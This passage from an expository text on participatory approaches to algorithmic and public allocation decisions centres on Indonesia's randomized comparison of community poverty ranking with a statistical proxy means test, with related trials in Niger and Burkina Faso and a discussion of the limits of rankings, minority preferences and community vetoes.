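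A ranking also can't express a wish for something that isn't on the list. A council of African American parents wanted good programmes in their own neighbourhoods so that children would not have to leave for a decent school, a wish that no ranking of the existing schools could convey. Similarly, participants in Pittsburgh could say which organization should receive a carload of bread, but not that the charity should hire drivers or that pantries needed bigger fridges. Birhane and colleagues make a related criticism of projects that give participants fixed tasks, such as improving a dataset's documentation, and leave no room to discuss what the data is for.

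Robertson and Salehi still think that combining people's preferences can build trust where those people have fairly equal power and resources, and they cite WeBuildAI in support. They also recommend letting people set a system's parameters as well as rank its results, as WeBuildAI did, and having them discuss the options together first. In 2014 a doctoral student used a simulation to show San Francisco officials that a proposal to give local children higher priority would make access less equal, and the officials rejected the proposal. Robertson and Salehi would like families to have similar tools. Mihalcea and colleagues would intervene earlier still. They would start from the problem without assuming that AI is the solution, and have research funders judge whether communities lead a project, not just whether it engages them.

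### A minority that loses every round

People can lose every vote even when they have equal power, good information and an open agenda. Ricci-De Lucca, Medikondla and colleagues (2026), in *Making Doula Coordination Breakdowns Visible*, ran into this problem while designing software for doulas, who support women before, during and after childbirth but are not medical staff. The team held sessions with five doulas and five mothers to learn where the doulas' work breaks down. The researchers and the doulas then separately rated possible features for the software.

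The doulas' ratings sometimes differed from the researchers', and the doulas also disagreed among themselves. The team first included every feature that both groups had rated highly, then added roughly the top quarter of what remained on each group's list, rather than averaging the scores. Neither group could outvote the other, so this rule protected the doulas from the researchers. It did not protect the mothers, who did not rate the features, or a doula who disagreed with her colleagues.

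The remaining features wait for later versions, and Ricci-De Lucca and colleagues warn that ranking alone could defer a minority's priorities indefinitely. Suppose four doulas rate a feature 2 out of 5, while the fifth, whose clients live far from any clinic, needs it more than any other feature and rates it 5. The average is 2.6. If each new version brings new ideas that everyone rates 3, the fifth doula's feature will never reach the top of the list.

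Repeated Borda votes carry the same risk. If a planner uses the same formulas and weights for every donation, a group that is in the minority once is likely to be in the minority repeatedly. WeBuildAI's formulas gave credit to organizations that had not received food recently, which spreads the food around but doesn't help voters whose views keep losing. An agency could reserve some decisions for each group's first choice, or give more weight to groups that have lost often. Either change would need justification, since a view can lose repeatedly because it is bad.

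### The power to stop a project

None of these repairs lets participants refuse the whole project. *Participatory AI* (2025), which draws on a Scandinavian tradition of involving workers in design, accepts that participation may not be enough when power is very unequal, and that communities sometimes need tools to resist a system. *The urban right to AI* (2026) proposes ways to contest a system, rights to audit it, and conditions that would trigger a pause.

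Birhane and colleagues describe a community that did refuse. Over ten days in 2018, Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language, enough to build speech recognition. They then kept companies from obtaining the recordings and insisted that Māori build any technology based on them and be the first to benefit from it. They could do this because they held the data. Homeless people in Allegheny County can't do the same because public agencies already have their data.

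A veto inside a project may also fail to control what happens outside it. Masakhane, a network of more than 400 people who build translation tools for African languages, votes on its agendas and gives members ways to object. But it shares its data, and Birhane and colleagues point out that a company could profit from that data without giving anything back to the speakers.

Some decisions also should not be left to any group of participants. Birhane and colleagues argue that participation can't replace democratic institutions, especially where the state uses force. *The Right to AI* (2025) likewise accepts that legal accountability may limit participation in health care and criminal justice. Even a well-run workshop with 20 residents could not have authorized Chicago's police list, and only a legislature could have passed the law that protects HIV data in the District of Columbia.

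People without a formal role in a project sometimes stop it anyway. Lee and colleagues cite Boston, where developers wrote software to set school start times and tried to reduce racial disparities. The developers overlooked other things that mattered to the families and schools, and after the community protested, the city did not adopt the software.

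## Villagers' own ranking of poverty against a statistical score in Indonesia

Researchers and the government in Indonesia compared participation with a formula written without it, which the Pittsburgh study did not do. They used cash payments, and the researchers randomly assigned some villages to have recipients chosen by a statistical score and others to have residents choose them. *Targeting the Poor* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2012) reports the results.

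The government had good reason to try a new way of choosing who received aid. In 2005 it had begun paying about $10 a month to 19.2 million households. The World Bank estimated that 45% of the money went to people who were not poor and that 47% of the poor received nothing. When the payments resumed in 2008, more than 2,000 village officials refused to take part because residents were protesting about who was on the lists of recipients.

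### Three ways to choose the recipients

The experiment covered one neighbourhood in each of 640 villages, with an average of 54 households per neighbourhood. Each recipient got a single payment of 30,000 rupiah, about $3, or slightly more than a labourer's daily wage. The government fixed the number of payments for each village in advance, and about 30% of households received one.

In 209 villages, officials used a proxy means test, a score that predicts how much a household consumes from things an interviewer can easily observe. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues report that at least fifty low- and middle-income countries use such tests. In Indonesia, officials visited every household and recorded 49 indicators, such as the type of roof, ownership of a motorbike and the head's education. They then calculated

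predicted consumption per person = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₄₉x₄₉

where each x is an indicator and each b is a weight estimated from earlier surveys in the same district. The households with the lowest predictions were paid. On average, the formulas explained 48% of the variation in consumption.

In 214 villages, residents chose the recipients at a meeting. A facilitator went from door to door to encourage attendance, and 45% of households came. Residents corrected a list of all households and spent 15 minutes discussing what distinguishes poor households from wealthy ones. The facilitator then hung a string across the room, labelled "poorest" at one end and "most well-off" at the other. He drew two cards from a shuffled stack of cards with household names on them, residents said which household was better off, and he placed the cards on the string. He added the rest one at a time, and after the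 first ten he compared each new card with the middle one to save time.

The ranking took about an hour and 40 minutes on average, and residents usually reached a consensus. They did not know how many payments the village would get, so they could not tell where the cutoff would fall. The facilitator assured them that the government would not interfere with their ranking.

The remaining 217 villages used a hybrid. Residents held the same kind of meeting, but the facilitator warned them that officials would check the households they ranked poorest. Officials then scored those households, one and a half times as many as there were payments, and paid the ones with the lowest scores. On Arnstein's ladder, residents in the meeting villages had delegated power over one decision, but in the hybrid villages officials could overrule them.

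### Slightly more errors, far fewer complaints

Before anyone mentioned the payments, a survey company measured consumption in nine households per village. Alatas and colleagues used a poverty line of about $2 per person per day, adjusted for local prices. They counted an error whenever a household below the line received nothing or a household above it was paid. In the table, the figures for the meeting and the hybrid are the average for the score plus each method's estimated difference from it.

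| | Score | Meeting | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| All households classified wrongly | 30% | 33% | 33% |
| Households above the line that were paid | 18% | 23% | 22% |
| Households below the line that were not paid | 52% | 54% | 53% |
| Complaints in the village comment box | 1.7 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Complaints to the neighbourhood head | 4.3 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Neighbourhood heads who thought the method appropriate | 57% | 94% | 76% |

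Overall, the meetings did worse than the score by three percentage points, a difference significant only at the 10% level. Most of the difference came from households near the poverty line, and the meetings did at least as well as the score at finding the very poor. Alatas and colleagues also simulated a larger programme that paid 100,000 rupiah a month. In the simulation, the poverty rate fell from 33.9% to 31.5% with the score and to 32.0% with the meetings, but the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant.

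However, the fixed quotas favoured the meetings, because a score can compare households in different villages, while a ranking shows only who is poorest within one. If the score had also been used to set the number of payments each village received, its advantage would have been about six points.

Central Java was the only one of the three provinces where researchers asked ordinary households how satisfied they were. In villages that used the score, 57% of households thought the list had missed someone poor, and the meetings reduced this share by 19 percentage points. Alatas and colleagues see no case for the hybrid. Households in villages that used the hybrid were no more satisfied than those in villages that used the score, and it was the most expensive method, at $213 per village including the value of residents' time, compared with $153 for the score and $110 for the meeting.

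### One list, two counts of errors

Suppose a village has six households and two payments to give out. A labourer's family consumes $1.50 per person per day, a young trader $1.80, a widow $2.10 and a carpenter's family $2.80. The other two households consume more. By the government's measure, the labourer and the trader are poor. Residents consider the labourer and the widow the poorest, because they know that the trader has a well-off brother who would help in a crisis, and that the widow has no earnings and is selling her belongings to buy food.

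| Households paid | Errors by consumption | Errors by residents' measure |
|---|---|---|
| Labourer and trader | 0 | 2 |
| Labourer and widow | 2 | 0 |
| Labourer and carpenter | 2 | 2 |

The second list contains two errors or none, depending on who defines poverty. An evaluator with only the consumption data could not tell it apart from the third list, which tired or badly informed residents might produce. Comparing both lists with the residents' measure shows the difference, because a mistake usually reduces agreement with every reasonable measure of poverty, while a different goal reduces agreement with one measure and increases it with another.

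Alatas and colleagues could make this comparison because survey respondents had also privately ranked the other surveyed households and placed themselves on a six-step ladder from poorest to richest. The table shows how closely each method's ranking matched four measures, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship.

| Measure of poverty | Score | Meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Measured consumption | 0.45 | 0.39 |
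| Other residents' private rankings | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Neighbourhood head's private ranking | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Household's rating of itself | 0.34 | 0.45 |

The rankings made at the meetings matched consumption less closely than the statistical score did, but matched the other three measures more closely. The private rankings are weak evidence by themselves, because residents who share a misconception about a neighbour would repeat it both privately and at the meeting. The self-ratings are better evidence, since people know their own circumstances.

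### Poor information, fatigue or a different idea of poverty

Residents may still have been trying to rank consumption with poor information. To test this, Alatas and colleagues compared households with the same score and found that those with higher measured consumption also ranked higher in residents' private rankings. Residents therefore knew things about consumption that the formula missed, but Alatas and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove they knew everything in the formula.

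Fatigue was a more serious problem. Because the cards were in random order, the researchers could compare households ranked early with those ranked late. The first household was 5.6 percentage points less likely to be misclassified than the last, though this estimate is uncertain (p = 0.11). If errors rose steadily, the average household would have been about 2.8 points more likely to be misclassified than the first, which is nearly the whole gap in error rates between the meetings and the score. Fatigue could explain much of why the meetings were less accurate than the score at identifying who was poor by consumption, but not why their rankings agreed better with people's ratings of themselves.

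The researchers then looked at how residents ranked households that consumed the same amount per person. In the private rankings, residents ranked widows about 10 percentile points poorer than other households. They also ranked households as poorer if someone was disabled or seriously ill, and as richer if they had relatives among the local leaders or kept more of their savings in a bank. Alatas and colleagues infer that residents consider how much a household could earn and how well it could survive a bad year.

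This inference could be wrong because surveys measure consumption imperfectly. A widow, for example, may be poorer than her recorded consumption suggests. Residents who cared only about consumption would then be right to rank her as poorer, but their better information would look like a different goal in the analysis.

Residents ranked larger households as richer than smaller ones with the same consumption per person, and members of larger households also rated themselves as better off. This is harder to attribute to residents correcting for survey error. Larger households usually consume less per person, so such a correction should have made residents rank them as poorer. Residents seem to have recognized that people who share a house and a kitchen each need less money, which the government's measure ignored.

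The residents' idea of poverty was also widely shared. The researchers held some meetings in the afternoon and others in the evening. The share of households represented by women was about 10 percentage points higher in the afternoon, but the results hardly differed. Together, these tests are good evidence that residents had a different goal, though they do not show how much of the three-point gap that goal caused.

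### Favouritism by local leaders

Local leaders might also have steered the payments to their friends. In half of the meeting and hybrid villages, the researchers limited the meeting to at most seven people, mostly local notables, invited by the neighbourhood head. Error rates were almost the same as at the open meetings, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a difference of three percentage points, which is as large as the gap the researchers were trying to explain.

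The lists of recipients show that leaders and their relatives were 6.7 percentage points less likely to be paid under open meetings than under the score. Even where only prominent villagers attended, leaders and their relatives gained no detectable advantage. But the payment was a single $3, which gave people little reason to cheat.

Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) therefore repeated the test with much more money at stake. *Does Elite Capture Matter?* covers 400 villages that were joining a programme worth $67 to $250 a year for six years. Half of the villages chose recipients at meetings, and half of those meetings were for leaders only. Again, leaders and their relatives were no more likely to benefit than other households with the same consumption.

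Alatas and colleagues found favouritism in three existing programmes. Holders of official posts and their relatives were 3 to 8 percentage points more likely to receive benefits than others who consumed as much, while informal leaders, such as teachers and religious figures, were 6 to 7 points less likely. They estimate that ending the officials' advantage would increase the programmes' benefit to welfare by only about half a percentage point of the maximum possible, compared with 7 to 17 points from a complete and accurate survey for the statistical score.

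These estimates suggest that governments often worry too much about corrupt village heads and too little about bad data. However, they measure welfare only by consumption, so they leave out the resentment that even a few undeserved payments can cause, which was one of the government's reasons for running the first experiment.

### Whether people valued the list or the meeting

People in the villages that held meetings may have been more satisfied because the lists were better or because they had a say. Alatas and colleagues found that people were just as satisfied when only prominent villagers had met, so attending in person was not essential. Satisfaction also did not depend on how closely a list matched the statistical score, which the researchers took as a sign that people valued knowing the process was local.

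*Welfare Measurement and Poverty Targeting Based on Participatory Wealth Rankings* (Wiegand, 2020) uses the same data to reach a different conclusion. Wiegand estimated how much weight residents gave to each household characteristic in their rankings, then used those weights to score households in villages that had never held a meeting. People there were more satisfied when the official list happened to match this new score, and the match explained their satisfaction better than a match with consumption did. After accounting for this match, he found little sign that households valued the ranking exercise itself. Neighbourhood heads still preferred the hybrid to the score.

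Wiegand's measure of a good list suits the question better because it is based on what residents said about poverty. But better lists were not randomly assigned, so the villages that had them may have differed in other ways that affected satisfaction.

If people mainly want a list that fits their idea of poverty, an agency can learn residents' weights in some villages and apply them in others. *A hybrid approach to targeting social assistance* (2022) proposes a method of this kind. It keeps the weighted sum of household characteristics but fits the weights to community rankings instead of consumption, so the objective comes from residents. But if people value making the decision themselves, a formula fitted to other villages' rankings would not satisfy them.

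### Worse results in Niger and Burkina Faso

A trial in Niger gave less encouraging results for community ranking. *Efficiency, Legitimacy, and Impacts of Targeting Methods* (Premand and Schnitzer, 2021) compared three ways of choosing who would get about $17 a month for two years in 318 villages. In each of 104 villages, residents formed three committees of five people. Each committee ranked every household, and the programme averaged the rankings. The other villages used either a consumption score or a formula for predicting food shortages.

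The consumption score found poorer people. Of its recipients, 93% were below the poverty line, compared with 85% of those the committees chose. Since 85% of the households the committees passed over were also poor, their choices were no better than random by this standard. The committees did choose households with less livestock and fewer possessions. But unlike the Indonesian meetings' choices, theirs did not match residents' own views of who was poor any better than the consumption score did, so a different idea of poverty is a less convincing explanation for their choices than it was in Indonesia.

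There was also evidence of favouritism. Committee members' households were 11.7 percentage points more likely to be chosen than others with similar consumption, assets and reputations for poverty. Nearly half of the people surveyed in these villages said that committee members tried to benefit themselves. Among people who received nothing, 65% in the committee villages wanted the same method used again. The share was 9 to 14 points higher in the villages that used formulas, even though people there were more likely to say that the method had selected someone who was not poor. They seem to have cared more about having a process that nobody in the village could manipulate than about having an accurate list.

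Several differences could explain the contrast with Indonesia. The payments in Niger totalled about $410 rather than $3, and fifteen people ranked the households instead of an open meeting. Most households in Niger were also so poor that neighbours had little basis for telling them apart, and the committees made more errors in villages with less inequality. The size of the payments is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the second Indonesian trial also involved large payments.

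Residents in Niger also did not always know each other. In 27% of cases, survey respondents did not know the household they were asked to rank. Each committee was more likely to wrongly exclude poor households that few people knew, though averaging the three committees' rankings removed this bias. Premand and Schnitzer connect this to later work by the Indonesian team, which found that community selection works better where a village's social network spreads information efficiently. A campaign that asks residents to nominate seeds also relies on their knowledge of each other.

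In Burkina Faso, a different idea of poverty explains the results better. In *Community-Based versus Statistical Targeting of Anti-Poverty Programs*, Hillebrecht, Klonner and colleagues compared the choices communities made in 2009 with those that four kinds of formula would have produced. In 36 villages, residents did no better than random selection at finding people with low consumption. In 22 semi-urban neighbourhoods, they did about 30% better than random, almost as well as the most accurate formula.

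The villagers gave a lot of weight to illness and old age, and households with sick or elderly members tended to consume more per person. If a survey counts medical bills as consumption, illness can make a household look richer. Hillebrecht and colleagues still found community selection more cost-effective than the formulas when benefits were of the usual size, because it cost so much less. This study was not a randomized trial, since the formulas were never used to choose real recipients.

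Consumption on the day of a survey is itself a proxy for need. *Dynamic Properties of Poverty Targeting* (Hillebrecht, Klonner and Pacere, 2020) points out that benefits often arrive long after selection and that households frequently move into and out of poverty. Villagers who favour an ageing couple over a young trader having a bad month may be making a reasonable forecast of who will need help when the benefits arrive.

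### Choosing recipients without writing the objective

The Indonesian score was a fairly simple formula, so the experiment does not show how residents would compare with the best modern methods. In the villages that used the score, its correlation with measured consumption was 0.53. Wiegand reached 0.72 with a more flexible model, although he fitted it to the same survey. Researchers have since tried predicting poverty from mobile phone records. *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (2022), a study from Afghanistan, reports that this could greatly reduce the cost of selection but warns that it may reinforce existing power structures. Predicting consumption more accurately would correct factual errors, but it would not give residents a reason to accept consumption as the right measure.

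Residents in Indonesia also never wrote an objective. The government decided to give the money to the poorest households, and it set the amount per household and the number of households each village could include. A village meeting could rank a widow as poorer than a trader, but it could not divide the money equally or spend it on a well. The researchers later inferred the residents' idea of poverty from these rankings, and no resident approved the weights they estimated.

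A ranking by neighbours can also fail people whom the neighbours dislike or ignore. Villagers at the meetings did not discriminate against ethnic minorities, and ranked them as slightly poorer than other households with the same consumption. But the survey did not identify people whom the village shunned for other reasons. In the private rankings, residents placed households with relatives in the village about four percentile points poorer than similar households without them, which would put newcomers and isolated people at a disadvantage. The difference was smaller at the meetings and not statistically significant.

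A public ranking can also shame the people near the bottom, and programme staff posted the lists of recipients at food stalls and mosques. *Targeting the poor*, by Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, describes a later Indonesian trial in which people in some villages could apply for help themselves. The recipients were poorer than those the score selected, and the method cost less to run. It also lets people seek help when their neighbours would not have put them forward.
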